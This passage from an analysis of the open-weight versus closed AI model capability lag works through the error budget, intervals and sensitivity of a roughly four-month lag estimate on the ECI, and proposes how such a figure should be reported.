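A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations, or two months, on either side, so a quoted lag of four months has an interval of two to six months. Leaving out the hidden dates narrows the interval to 2.2 to 5.8 months.

The score error accounts for most of the total because squaring the errors increases the largest one's share. Removing the release error would reduce the total only from 1.2 to 1.1 months, while halving the score error would reduce it to 0.9. The total probably counts some error twice, because part of the difference between the four record-holders' lags comes from near misses, which are caused by score errors.

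When a lag is based on one follower, no averaging reduces its error. Suppose the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of two points, which is equivalent to 1.7 months. The actual value depends on how much error the scores share. Combining this in quadrature with 0.9 months for the hidden dates gives a standard deviation of 1.9 months, or a 90% interval of about three months either way. Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 and each of AISI's comparisons are single-model lags, although their tests may have larger or smaller errors than the ECI.

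The analyst's choices don't belong in this sum. A match rule isn't chosen at random, so it has no standard deviation, and an interval that combines several rules doesn't help a reader who needs one in particular. The next table shows what the lag of about four months would become if each choice were changed on its own.

| Choice | In the four-month estimate | Alternative | Lag with the alternative (months) |
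|---|---|---|---|
| Match rule | Statistical tie | Strictly higher score | 6 |
| Start of the clock | Last day the matched model was on top | Release of the matched model | About 5.3 |
| Days included | Every day | Only the days of open-weight records | About 3 |
| Benchmarks | Mostly public | Private | Up to almost 8 |

Epoch calculated the first alternative. With the two-point margin applied to the May 2026 scores, counting from the matched model's release adds 40 days on average, and measuring the lag only on release days removes about 30. The number in the last row is the least certain in the table. It relies on *How far behind are open models* being right that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, and on the same being true of the ECI.

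The random error applies to each alternative separately. With the exact rule, the lag would be about six months, give or take two. The interval of two to six months around the tie-rule estimate shows how much that estimate might change if Epoch repeated the exercise with new test results and different releases. But four months isn't the middle of the plausible lags, because the tie rule already allows for score error when it counts a follower with a lower score as having caught up. The exact rule is therefore the better starting point for an analyst who wants a best estimate with an interval around it.

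Neither table includes errors that affect only one side, such as faulty hosting of open-weight models. If scores rise 14 points a year, a two-point error of this kind would make the measured lag about 1.7 months too long.

The budget also helps in judging whether the lag grew from three months to four. If two separate averages each have a random error of 1.2 months, the difference between them has a random error of 1.7 months, and a 90% interval for the change extends 2.8 months either way. Using a single edition of the index for both periods would cancel some of the score error, but a one-month change would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

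### What a quoted lag should state

"Open models are four months behind" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. A fuller version of the same result takes only a few sentences:

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on the May 2026 edition of the ECI. A closed model counted as matched if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of paired resamples, and the lag was measured from the last day that the closed frontier counted as matched. If the open-weight model must instead have a strictly higher score, the average lag is six months. Four models held the top open-weight score during the period.

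The edition matters because the same models' scores can differ by several points between editions. The dates and the word "average" make clear that the lag varied over the period and that each day counted equally. Readers need the match rule and the start of the clock to compare the figure with another group's. The six-month alternative shows how much the figure depends on the rule, and the number of record-holders is included so that readers don't treat 148 days as a large sample.

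The statement still lacks an interval for the lag in months. Epoch AI already has the resampled scores to calculate one, since it used them to decide which models were tied. It could compute the average lag in each resample and report the middle 90% of those averages. Readers would also need to know what stayed fixed, because if the release dates and the list of models did, the interval would cover only score error.
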